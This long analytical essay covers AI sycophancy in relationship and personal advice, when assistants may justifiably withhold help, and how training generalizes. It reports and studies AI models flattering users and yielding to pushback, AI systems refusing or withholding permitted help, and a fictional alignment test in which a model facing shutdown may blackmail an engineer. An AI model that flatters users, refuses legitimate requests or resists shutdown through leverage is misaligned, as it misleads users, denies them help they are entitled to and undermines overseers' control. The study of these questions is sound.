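Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included the neutral comparison and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. People with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

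People with the agreeable version reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had labeled the measure exploratory in advance. The agreeable group spent just as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points more understood by other people than by the assistant, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group.

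Ibrahim and colleagues think that people became less satisfied with friends and relatives by comparison with an assistant that effortlessly made them feel understood. Their analysis fits this explanation but can't prove it, because they didn't randomly assign how understood people felt. Akbulut and colleagues found that people became less comfortable asking friends for advice, which is also consistent with the explanation. But someone's satisfaction score would fall whether she had started to expect too much of her friends or had noticed that they never listen.

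In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the effects of one conversation with the agreeable assistant and one with the neutral assistant. They found that the agreeable assistant didn't make people blame the other person more or make them less willing to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but this result is a reason to suspect that the disapproving model in their study produced part of the effect they found.

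People still liked being agreed with. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the agreeable one, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that theirs had given the most useful advice.

### Anthropic's count of sycophantic advice

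In those experiments, researchers had instructed the models to agree. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures how often its assistant, Claude, agrees in ordinary use. Anthropic took a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it by user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives.

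An automated grader, itself a Claude model, then looked for sycophancy by checking, for example, whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations but in 25 percent of those about relationships. Relationships were the topic of 12 percent of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

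Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back (18 percent of conversations) than when they didn't (9 percent). Users pushed back in 21 percent of relationship conversations and 15 percent of conversations on other topics. Anthropic suggests that this helps explain the high rate for relationships, but it can't explain much by itself. If pushback adds 9 points to the rate, a 6-point increase in how often users push back would add only about half a point, and the rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall rate. Pushback may matter much more when people are talking about a partner. Another likely cause is that Claude has only one side of the story and nothing to check it against.

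Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, gave 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then asked, "Are you sure?" After this mild follow-up, the models accepted the user's assumptions and moral position more often than in their first answers. The size of the change is uncertain because the human and automated graders often disagreed about whether an answer had accepted the user's assumptions.

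Anthropic used the patterns it had found to write artificial relationship conversations for training its next models. It then tested Claude Opus 4.7 by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In the relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test used deliberately difficult cases, so the result doesn't mean that the 25 percent rate in ordinary use fell to 12.5 percent. Anthropic also notes that much else had changed between the two models, so the new training data may not account for all of the improvement.

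The result is welcome, but it concerns the model's conduct. It doesn't show that anyone's marriage or family life improved, or even that people acted differently. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't learn this from transcripts and suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

A model can also get a better sycophancy score while giving worse advice, for example by disagreeing with people who are right. *Social Sycophancy* introduced the ELEPHANT test, which counts comforting language as one of the signs of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) describes an experiment with replies written to score as low as possible on three of ELEPHANT's measures. The replies passed, but most failed to give users the validation that the facts justified. If the woman's sister has just lied to her, a reply can tell her that her anger makes sense without flattering her.

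### Why one side of a story proves little

Suppose that 95 percent of people whose partner is at fault in a quarrel say so, and that 65 percent of people whose partner is not at fault say so too. An assistant that knows nothing else should start at even odds. This is what it would encounter among 200 users:

| | User blames the partner | User doesn't blame the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is at fault | 95 | 5 |
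| Partner is not at fault | 65 | 35 |

Of the 160 users who blame their partner, 95 are right, so the probability that the partner is at fault is

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.5) = 0.59

The accusation raises the probability only from 50 to 59 percent. An assistant that sided with all 160 of these users would be wrong about 65 of the absent partners. Anthropic gives "definitely gaslighting" as an example of a verdict that Claude shouldn't reach from one person's account, and a 59 percent probability doesn't justify "definitely."

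Repeating the accusation shouldn't change the estimate, because a user who is wrong can repeat it just as easily. If the assistant treated each repetition as new evidence of the same strength, its estimate would reach 87 percent after four repetitions. Claude may be doing something similar when it gives in to users who push back.

An account that goes against the user's own interest is much more informative. Of the 40 users who don't blame their partner, only 5 (12.5 percent) have a partner who is at fault. This lends some support to the Reddit verdicts that Cheng and colleagues used. The crowd also heard only one side of the story, but it condemned these posters on facts they had chosen to reveal. Verdicts that clear the poster deserve less trust.

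The percentages are invented, and in real quarrels both people are often partly at fault. But an accusation is still weak evidence if people would make it almost as often when it was false as when it was true.

### What an assistant can still do

A company can correct known faults without deciding whether the sisters should make up. It can train its assistant not to declare an absent person in the wrong, and not to drop a sound assessment just because the user repeats a complaint. Anthropic also found Claude reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because users had asked it to. In a pilot for their trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their model was making conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main study. Reviewers can look for all of these faults in transcripts, but the results would not prove that users' relationships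 improved.

An assistant can also ask about the partner's side. The most useful questions are those whose answers depend on who was at fault. Suppose that 40 percent of partners who are at fault have apologized, compared with 8 percent of those who aren't, and that this doesn't depend on whether the user blames them. If the user reports an apology, the probability that the partner is at fault rises from 59 to 88 percent. If the user reports no apology, it falls to 49 percent. The user may misreport this too, but the assistant learns more from one such question than from another page of complaints.

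The assistant could ask the woman what her sister would say about the quarrel. If she doesn't know or doesn't want to discuss it, the assistant can still write the message. It can decline to judge who was right and mention that a particular sentence sounds final, leaving the decision to her.

Cheng goes further and recommends against using AI as a substitute for other people in such matters, according to HealthDay. A friend usually hears only one side too, but may have known the sister for years.

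### When someone is being abused

An assistant that refuses to take sides can fail someone who is being abused. If a woman writes that her partner takes her wages, reads her messages and has threatened her, a reply that there are two sides to every story could persuade her to stay. *Social Sycophancy* faults a model for suggesting ways of coping to someone who should leave a toxic relationship. In one of its examples, a user felt that everything their boyfriend said was a lie. A human adviser told the user to end the relationship, partly because the boyfriend was stealing the user's medication, while GPT-4o suggested open communication and professional help.

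An assistant can respond to danger without first deciding who is to blame for the quarrel. It should explain how to reach a helpline or plan a safe exit even when abuse seems unlikely, because reading this takes a safe woman only a minute, and a woman in danger could die without it. A confident verdict on the quarrel is riskier, because an abuser can also tell a one-sided story and could show the verdict to his partner as proof that she is the problem. A specific threat is also much stronger evidence of danger than a general complaint, since far fewer people would falsely report a threat. When there are signs of danger, the assistant shouldn't suggest that a woman ask her partner for his version, because doing so could put her at greater risk.

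This works only if the assistant recognizes the danger, and people who are being abused often play it down or blame themselves. A woman in an abusive relationship may say that a quarrel was her own fault because she is afraid of her partner, yet by the arithmetic above, her statement is strong evidence that he did nothing wrong. An assistant that helps her write an apology should therefore be ready to ask what she thinks will happen if she doesn't send it.

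## Deciding when an assistant may withhold help or push back

Asking that woman what would happen if she didn't send her apology interferes very little, because she can ignore the question and send the apology anyway. Refusing to help her write it would interfere much more, and could put her in danger if the assistant had misjudged her situation. An assistant therefore needs a stronger justification for responses that leave someone less choice.

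The table lists five responses, from mildest to strongest, to the woman who asks for the cheapest car loan while she owes money on two credit cards.

| Response | What the assistant does | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Compares the loans and mentions what her cards cost | The information is true, brief and relevant |
| Ask about the goal | Asks whether she cares more about low payments or about owing less | Her answer would change the help, and she can skip the question |
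| Disagree | Compares the loans, but tells her that borrowing more looks like a mistake, and why | The assistant has enough facts to hold a view, and she can check its reasons |
| Add delay | Compares the loans only after she has looked up her cards' interest rate | Waiting costs her little, and there is evidence that people choose better afterward |
| Withhold | Declines to compare the loans | She has a goal that the comparison would defeat, refusing serves that goal, and someone entitled to make the rule has made it |

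With the first three responses, she still gets the comparison she asked for. The order is rough, since a short delay may bother her less than an objection that comes up in every message. The order also assumes the assistant is open about what it is doing. If it quietly left the cheapest loan off the list, it would be withholding help too, and she couldn't object because she wouldn't know.

An assistant's refusal is milder than a law, as a company might point out, because a user can still compare loans on another website. But Anthropic found that some people had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and a refusal hurts them more than it hurts someone with an accountant.

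### How well tutoring supports withholding

The argument from tutoring works only if withholding help benefits students. The Turkish trial suggests that it can, but only compared with a plain chat window that left students worse off than no AI. Contractor and Reyes, however, found that ordinary chatbots left students better off.

Researchers gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. About half the students could use any AI tool, and the researchers gave them a ChatGPT account with no tutoring instructions. Roughly two-thirds of this group used it. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, both without help.

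Students with AI access scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher on the second, although the second result is less certain (p = 0.068). They were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted doing so cuts the first gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules during the second test, a week later.

A research assistant also read the chat logs to see how students had used the AI. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each kind of user and the students who had no access.

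| What students had the AI do | First essay, AI available | Essay a week later, no AI | Test a week later, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain things | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Explain things and write for them | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Write for them | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

Students who only had the AI write for them handed in the best essays but showed no benefit a week later. This fits the view of the plain chat window as a crutch, but the evidence is thin. Of the roughly 70 students who used the chat window, only 9 percent, or about six people, used it this way. They also chose to do so, so they may have cared less about the topic from the start. Students who had the AI do some of the writing did about as well a week later as those who only wanted explanations. A tutor that refused to write anything would have restricted all of these students to help perhaps six.

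Contractor and Reyes also surveyed 14 other randomized trials that compared students with and without AI. On average, AI raised scores on unaided tests by 0.19 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Some of these trials used specially designed tutors, but harm was not typical even with ordinary chatbots.

In six experiments, four of them also among the 14, researchers steered some students toward learning from an AI tool and compared them with students who used the same tool without the steering. Steering raised later scores in four of the six, but it didn't always involve withholding answers. The Turkish tutor withheld them, and its students scored 0.18 SD higher than those with the plain version. Written guidance on how to use the AI raised scores by 0.22 SD in another trial, and requiring students to take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14 SD in a third. Written guidance did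 not raise scores in one of the other trials, and neither did a specially designed programming tutor. The students and subjects differed too much to show which method is best, but students can sometimes learn more even when the assistant doesn't refuse them anything.

### A ten-minute delay that didn't help

One of the 14 trials, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), directly tested delaying access to a tutor. In it, 334 university students in Berlin studied an economics textbook for 25 minutes. One group had only the textbook. A second group also had an AI tutor, built on GPT-4, that answered questions about the text. A third had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use the tutor. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the book or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

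The researchers had predicted that the delay would help by making students read before they asked. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the textbook, while students who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two tutor groups, 0.21 SD, is also uncertain (p = 0.066). The trial therefore does not support the delay, and it is weak evidence that the delay lowered scores.

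Students with unrestricted access read for nearly six minutes on average before asking the tutor anything, then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues think the wait disrupted their studying, because they had to save up questions instead of clearing up confusion at once. A simpler explanation is that they had the tutor for 15 minutes instead of 25.

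The Berlin tutor never withheld an answer, so this trial doesn't contradict the Turkish one. The Turkish students could have the chatbot solve their practice problems, whereas the Berlin students were reading and had no exercises for the tutor to solve.

Even within education, the evidence supports only the claim that withholding answers can prevent a loss of learning when students would otherwise have the tool do the exercise that builds the skill. This doesn't mean that less help generally leads to more learning, and many people who ask for advice aren't trying to learn anything.

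### When philosophers allow interference

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good isn't a sufficient reason. But he allowed people to reason with someone, persuade him and even plead with him. An assistant that informs, asks questions or disagrees is well within these limits.

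An assistant that declines a request doesn't force anyone to do anything, so Mill's principle doesn't settle whether it may refuse. But his practical argument still applies. People usually know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, and outsiders who interfere are likely to do it wrongly and in the wrong place. An assistant is also an outsider when it has read only four lines about a quarrel.

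Mill allowed an exception for a man about to step onto a bridge that others know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, they may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, they should warn him and let him decide. Mill also exempted children from his principle, which is one reason to be careful about borrowing rules from schools.

Gerald Dworkin allowed more in his essay *Paternalism* (1972), arguing that reasonable people would accept some limits in advance as insurance against their own weakness, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. But Dworkin placed the burden of proof on whoever interferes. They must show how serious and likely the harm is, and choose the method that restricts the person least, even if it costs more. For example, a company couldn't justify refusing to compare loans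 if telling the woman what her cards charge would do as much good.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg asked whether a person's choice is really their own. *Soft paternalism* allows interference only when a choice isn't voluntary enough, for instance because the person has the facts wrong or is too distressed to think, or when a pause is needed to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* allows overriding even informed and voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted the soft kind and rejected the hard kind.

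He illustrated the difference with a doctor whose patient asks for a harmful drug. One patient wants it because he doesn't believe it is harmful. A second wants it because it is harmful. A third knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it. The first patient is mistaken about a fact, so refusing him doesn't go against anything he really wants. With the second, the doctor has good reason to suspect that something is wrong and to withhold the drug until that is settled. Refusing the third for his own good would be hard paternalism.

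The woman with the credit cards resembles the first patient if she thinks her cards charge 2 percent when they charge 22, and telling her the real rate is enough. She resembles the third patient if she knows the rate and wants the car anyway. The man who asks again about his email is harder to classify. A soft paternalist might accept a short delay if he is asking compulsively, but an assistant can't tell whether he is from the request alone.

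Feinberg demanded clearer signs of a voluntary choice when the risk was greater or the harm harder to undo. By that standard, an assistant has more reason to suggest waiting overnight before sending a message that ends contact with a sister than to question a recipe. But an adviser can call any choice it dislikes confused or rash. The test is safest when it depends on a mistake another person could check, such as a wrong interest rate.

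### Better off by whose judgment

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended steering people's choices without forbidding any of them, provided that the steering makes people better off "as judged by themselves." This test seems to avoid imposing anyone else's values. For example, a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it might choose fruit. An assistant that suggests desserts also has to put one first.

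The economist Robert Sugden objects that people may have no settled judgment for the cafeteria to follow. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden considered a customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. He may have the facts right and reason well both times, and just want whichever he sees first. In that case, neither choice is a mistake, and he has no hidden set of consistent preferences for an adviser to uncover. The objection also counts against Kleinberg and colleagues' model of engagement, which treats the judgment of a user's deliberate side as what the user really wants.

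Sunstein replied in 2018 that the test still works in many cases, such as for people who have a clear goal but lack a fact, like a driver looking for the quickest route, and for people who know they have trouble controlling themselves and would welcome help. He conceded that the test gives no single answer for people who would be content with whatever they were steered toward. Sugden doubts that as many people welcome help as Sunstein supposes, since someone can wish he ate less cake without wanting anyone else to manage what he eats.

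Sunstein's reply works well for the woman who doesn't know what her cards charge. It works much less well for dessert, because a man may enjoy the cake tonight and regret eating it in the morning.

People can also approve of a restriction that doesn't help them. In the Berlin trial, making students wait ten minutes before using the tutor probably lowered their scores. Yet students believed on average that they should read for even longer, 15 to 17 minutes, before turning to a tutor. Those who had to wait also enjoyed studying more than students with only the textbook did, by 0.31 SD, and were about as confident in their results as students with unrestricted access.

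Experience may improve such judgments. In the Middlebury experiment, students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their later test score by 25.5 percentage points, while students who had been allowed to use AI estimated 3.0 points. The actual effect was 3.9 points. A company that wants to know whether users approve of pushback should therefore ask people who have experienced it. It should also measure results, because the Berlin students had tried the delay and still overestimated how well they did.

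### How advice about means becomes advice about ends

In a later encyclopedia article, Dworkin illustrated the difference between paternalism about means and paternalism about ends. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience, making her wear a seat belt is paternalism about means, because it serves a goal she already has. Making a motorcyclist wear a helmet is paternalism about ends if he would rather feel the wind in his hair than be safe, since it overrules that preference.

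The course sets the goal, so a tutor mostly decides how to help the student reach it. If the student thinks she would learn more from the answer than from a hint, and the tutor disagrees, a test can show who was right.

Suppose an assistant refuses to plan a six-week diet for the man with the wedding and offers a slower one. This corrects his means if he wants to be healthier, but overrules his goal if he wants to fit into his suit, and the assistant can't tell from his request which he wants. It can avoid this problem by describing his goal more broadly, as long-term health or happiness, so that fitting into the suit is only a means. But almost any goal becomes a means if the description is broad enough, so an adviser with permission to correct people's means can soon overrule almost any goal.

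A syllabus sets a specific goal, such as learning algebra. A mathematics tutor therefore can't replace that goal with a broader one, such as living well, and decide that the student should spend the time outdoors instead.

Recommending a number can also involve choosing between ends, even when the question seems to be only about means. When GPT-5.2 advised on how much to save each month, it put well-being in old age ahead of well-being now, though nobody had asked it to.

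Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support human flourishing, but they warn that such a system could have hidden values, push people toward a narrow set of goals and present this as kindness. They want users and communities to decide what the system pursues, and some users to be free to choose one that just follows instructions. But the account of flourishing they draw on includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, so an assistant using it could find a reason to object to nearly any request.

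Letting the user choose the goal is sound, but someone who asks for a cake recipe usually hasn't mentioned one, so the assistant has to guess or ask.

### A rule for withholding help

Suppose an assistant believes that withholding would serve a certain goal, and there is a probability p that the person has that goal. If the assistant is right, withholding leaves the person better off by b than helping would. If it is wrong, withholding leaves the person worse off by c. On average, withholding is better than helping only if

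pb − (1 − p)c > 0

which is the same as

p > c / (b + c)

If b is 1 and c is 2, so that a mistake does twice as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 2/3. A student who has enrolled in a course and is working through its exercises very likely wants to learn the material, so a tutor may well meet that threshold. A stranger who asks for a cake recipe may be cutting down on dessert, but probably isn't.

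The assistant can also ask people whether they have the goal. If they answer accurately, it can withhold help from those who do and help everyone else. If the time and annoyance of being asked reduce each person's gain by 0.1, the average gain is pb − 0.1. The probabilities below are invented, and the gains are relative to simply helping.

| Person | Chance that the guess about the goal is right | Average gain from withholding | Average gain from asking first |
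|---|---|---|---|
| Student working on a course exercise | 0.98 | +0.94 | +0.88 |
| Man who mentioned a diet last week and now wants a cake recipe | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| Stranger who wants a cake recipe | 0.20 | −1.40 | +0.10 |

The man who mentioned a diet is just over the threshold, and asking him is much better than refusing. With these numbers, asking is better than withholding help whenever the assistant is less than 95 percent sure. A rule that compared only helping and withholding would therefore lead to far too many refusals.

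Asking is barely worthwhile for the stranger. If the burden of being asked were 0.25 instead of 0.1, the assistant should give the recipe without asking. A question about dieting could burden someone recovering from an eating disorder much more than that.

Answers can also be wrong, perhaps because people like to sound disciplined. Suppose one in five answers is wrong. Among 100 strangers, 16 of the 20 who are cutting down would say so, and so would 16 of the 80 who aren't. So someone who says they are cutting down has a 50 percent chance of telling the truth. That is still below the threshold, so the assistant should provide the recipe, and it could also offer a lighter one.

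How sure an assistant must be before withholding help also depends on the stakes. When someone asks yet again about chest pain, a mistaken refusal could be fatal. If a mistaken refusal would do 100 times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the assistant would have to be more than 99 percent sure that refusing was right. The stakes are reversed in Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Being grabbed for a moment harms him very little compared with falling, so bystanders may seize him without being at all sure what he wants, provided there is no time to shout a warning.

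Even certainty about the user's goal can't justify withholding help unless withholding serves that goal, which means b has to be positive. The Berlin researchers paid their students for correct answers, so they could be practically certain that the students wanted to score well, but the delay still seems to have lowered scores. Trials have estimated b for some tutors, but there are hardly any estimates for an assistant that refuses to write a meal plan or compare loans.

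The rule also treats a refusal as harmless whenever the guess is right. Many people would disagree, because an adult who can't get what he asked for has lost something even if he benefits. If every refusal causes a loss d, whether or not the guess is right, the threshold rises to (c + d) / (b + c). With d at 0.5, it rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Once d is as large as b, the threshold reaches 1, and withholding help isn't justified even when the assistant is certain of its guess. Someone close to Mill's view would give d a high value for adults, while most teachers would give it a low one for a fourteen-year-old with homework.

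### Whether trained conduct carries over

Companies can't work out b, c and d for every request, so they train an assistant on some conversations and hope that it will behave well in others. If a company trains an assistant to hold back answers from students, it may or may not also hold back when someone asks about a diet. If this behavior doesn't carry over, good behavior as a tutor is no evidence of good behavior as an adviser. If it does, people who never agreed to be taught may be refused answers as if they were students.

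Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that some training affects a model's behavior in situations very different from those it was trained on. They mostly tested older versions of Claude in fictional dilemmas where the model acts on its own with software tools. In one, a model facing shutdown has learned that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and can blackmail him. Without extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests.

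Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well cut the rate only to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling this training lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on dilemmas like the tests didn't improve results on separate audits of the model's behavior.

The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. These conversations worked as well on the tests as the largest set of similar dilemmas, used about 1/28 as much text, and also improved the results of a separate audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate of misbehavior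 was 19 percent.

This implies that a company building a tutor should train it on the reasons for holding back as well as the behavior. For example, the tutor might hold back because a student has chosen to learn algebra and the exercise helps only if she does it herself. That reason also applies to other people who have taken on something similar, but it gives no grounds for refusing a stranger a cake recipe. This is still an extrapolation, because people disagree about when an adviser should refuse, while nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues also don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

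A more recent assessment from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than an experimental result, and it is compatible with the earlier results, in which the most obvious kind of training also generalized poorly. But it is a good reason not to assume that an assistant with good habits as a tutor will have them in other roles.

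Models can also learn different lessons from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the documents differed. From the same tutoring conversations, one model might learn to respect a goal that the student has chosen, and another might learn that people who ask for answers don't know what is good for them. Both would look like good tutors, and the difference would show only when someone asked for another kind of help, such as a recipe.

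The most direct evidence about everyday advice comes from Anthropic, which trained Claude on relationship conversations to make it less sycophantic. In tests, the next two models were less sycophantic in every kind of personal guidance the company tracks, including health and money. In one conversation that wasn't about relationships, a user wanted praise for a piece of writing and then an estimate of their intelligence based on it. An older model flattered the user, while the new Claude Mythos Preview declined because it didn't have enough information. Other changes to the models may explain part of the improvement. To find out, the company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the relationship conversations and one without.

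Less flattery is better in almost every area, so a company can welcome that change if it spreads beyond tutoring. Withholding help is different, because it may be right for an enrolled student but wrong for someone else. A company could test whether its assistant makes this distinction by giving it pairs of requests with the same wording, one from a person who has signed up to learn something and one from a person who hasn't. It could start with algebra, then try recipes and loans. If the assistant withholds help equally often from both people, it has learned to do so whether or not someone has signed up to learn.

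## Obtaining consent without a school

Someone who has signed up for an algebra course has given a tutor more permission than a stranger who types in the same question. Signing up is a form of consent, and consent has at least five parts. The person has to be able to understand and weigh the decision (capacity), know what they are agreeing to (disclosure) and be free to say no (voluntariness). The permission also needs limits (scope), and the person must be able to take it back (withdrawal).

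| Part of consent | At school | When an adult opens a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A guardian decides for a child who is too young to | The law presumes that adults can decide, and nobody checks whether this one is drunk, manic or exhausted |
| Disclosure | The school publishes a syllabus and explains its rules | The company publishes terms of service, usually without explaining what it rewarded the assistant for in training |
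| Voluntariness | Guardians may choose the school, but the child usually has to go | She can close the app, unless she has come to depend on it |
| Scope | The syllabus and timetable limit the teacher to a subject and an hour | Missing, because the same chat window takes questions about algebra, debt and her sister |
| Withdrawal | Guardians can complain or move the child | She can leave, but often can't switch off one behavior and keep the rest |

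Children give very little of this consent themselves. Most countries make schooling compulsory, so a fourteen-year-old who hates having to make a first attempt must do it anyway. Tutoring therefore relies on the school for authority as well as consent. Students may tolerate a strict tutor only because they are used to doing what teachers tell them.

This authority doesn't extend to adults' private lives. No law requires a forty-year-old woman to take lessons on how to treat her sister. An assistant needs her own consent to withhold help from her, so someone has to supply the parts missing from the right-hand column.

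### A mode that people choose

The optional well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would be one way to obtain users' consent, and companies could leave the ordinary assistant as it is. Users would choose between a concierge that obeys, a collaborator and a coach that challenges them, after reading a plain description of when each will object and how it handles risky requests.

When the assistant objects, it gives a short reason based on evidence or on a goal she has stated. She can overrule the objection, change the goal or switch roles. The company publishes what it optimized each mode for, and it reruns the same tests after major updates to check whether a new version has become more flattering or more withholding.

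When the man asks for reassurance a fourth time, a coach of this kind could slow the conversation down, point out that he keeps asking, and ask whether he wants a different mode, without having to refuse him. The proposal handles disclosure and withdrawal fairly well, but it handles capacity less well, because he might choose or drop the coach when he can't think clearly.

A menu's design also influences which role people choose. If the company preselects the concierge, most users will probably keep it, just as most new employees stayed in the American pension plan that enrolled them automatically. Calling the coach "honest mode" would push users toward it. Anderson and colleagues concede this and want audits to cover defaults and labels too. A company could instead make everyone choose, with the roles in random order, though some people would pick one just to get past the screen.

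Perhaps few people want the mode. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers, of whom only 1.31 percent had set a voluntary limit. In Australia, 0.71 percent of betting customers who got a message about deposit limits set one, compared with 0.08 percent of those who got no message. Uptake may be higher for assistants, since 45 percent of people in the unlabeled comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the neutral or the challenging version.

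If only 1.31 percent of 100 million users chose the mode, that would still be 1.3 million people, and low uptake is no reason to deny it to them. At that rate, a company could also find enough volunteers for a proper test by offering the mode to about 240,000 users, since the earlier formula gives a sample of about 3,140 people to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The result would apply only to the kind of person who volunteers.

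The override is harder to defend. Suppose the man chooses the coach while calm at six in the evening, then overrules it at midnight when he is upset. The mode has failed at the moment he wanted it for. Anderson and colleagues would still let him overrule it, because they want users to stay in control, and the coach has at least given him a reason and a pause. If he wants more than a pause, he has to give up some control in advance, as adults already do with gambling and psychiatric treatment.

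### Banning oneself from gambling

Gamstop is a British scheme through which people ban themselves from online gambling. According to the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion with GAMSTOP* (2021), gambling businesses must take part and update their lists of banned customers every 24 hours. People who register promise not to look for ways around the ban. Terms run from six months to five years. Gamstop (2026) reports that 614,738 people were on the register in July, and that more than half had chosen the longest term.

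Nobody can lift the ban before the term ends, including the person who asked for it. Gamstop's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?* explains that the ban then continues for up to seven more years unless the person requests a code and telephones. They must then wait 24 hours after the call.

Users of Gamstop, the UK self-exclusion scheme for gambling, report good results. The research company Ipsos surveyed 4,650 of them, and 80 percent would recommend it, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK Gamstop self-exclusion scheme*. SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025) reports that three-quarters had stopped gambling online and almost half had stopped gambling altogether. But some of them would probably have cut down anyway, just as people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved.

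Many people also get around their bans. About 8 percent of Gamstop's users have bet with unlicensed operators, some of which advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop" casinos, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). Sweden's national self-exclusion scheme covers all licensed gambling, yet *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* found that 38 percent of the self-excluded online gamblers it surveyed had gambled anyway. They typically use foreign sites, according to *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023).

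*Self-exclusion from gambling*, a skeptical review, cites a survey of people who had banned themselves for life. Only 13 percent had not gambled at all over an average of 6.1 years. Complete abstinence is a harsh test, since someone who gambled twice in six years may have benefited a great deal.

Better-controlled studies have had mixed results. Riley and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which a seven-day ban reduced cravings but not gambling. In a study of online poker players, those who had banned themselves spent less time and money on the game than similar players, even a year after their bans ended. But heavy gamblers who chose bans of under three months spent just as much money as similar players. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level*, a review of earlier reviews, found the evidence too weak for a firm conclusion.

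Casinos and relatives can also have people banned against their will. In a study that Riley and colleagues cite, people with voluntary bans and people with imposed bans had reduced their gambling by similar amounts eight years later. If that holds more widely, a person's agreement has little effect on whether a ban works, even though it is a large part of what justifies it. A company therefore can't use good results as evidence that its users consented.

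### Instructions for a future crisis

In a psychiatric advance directive, someone who is well sets out how others should treat them if a later episode leaves them unable to decide. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of such directives with 394 French adults who had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related illness and had been hospitalized against their will in the previous year. The researchers offered a randomly chosen half the help of a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness, in writing a directive. The others heard about directives and could write one themselves.

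Over the next year, hospitals forcibly admitted 27.0 percent of the first group and 39.9 percent of the second, a difference of 13 percentage points (95 percent interval 4 to 22). Total admissions, both forced and voluntary, differed much less, at 35.7 and 39.9 percent, and chance could explain that difference. The offer may therefore have affected whether people were admitted by force more than whether they were admitted at all.

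The effect of the documents themselves is less clear. Only 55 percent of the first group completed one. Staff followed a directive in a crisis for 22 people in that group and 5 in the other. Even if each of those directives had prevented a forced admission, they would account for only 17 of the 26 fewer people admitted by force. Talking to a peer worker or spotting a relapse sooner may have helped too.

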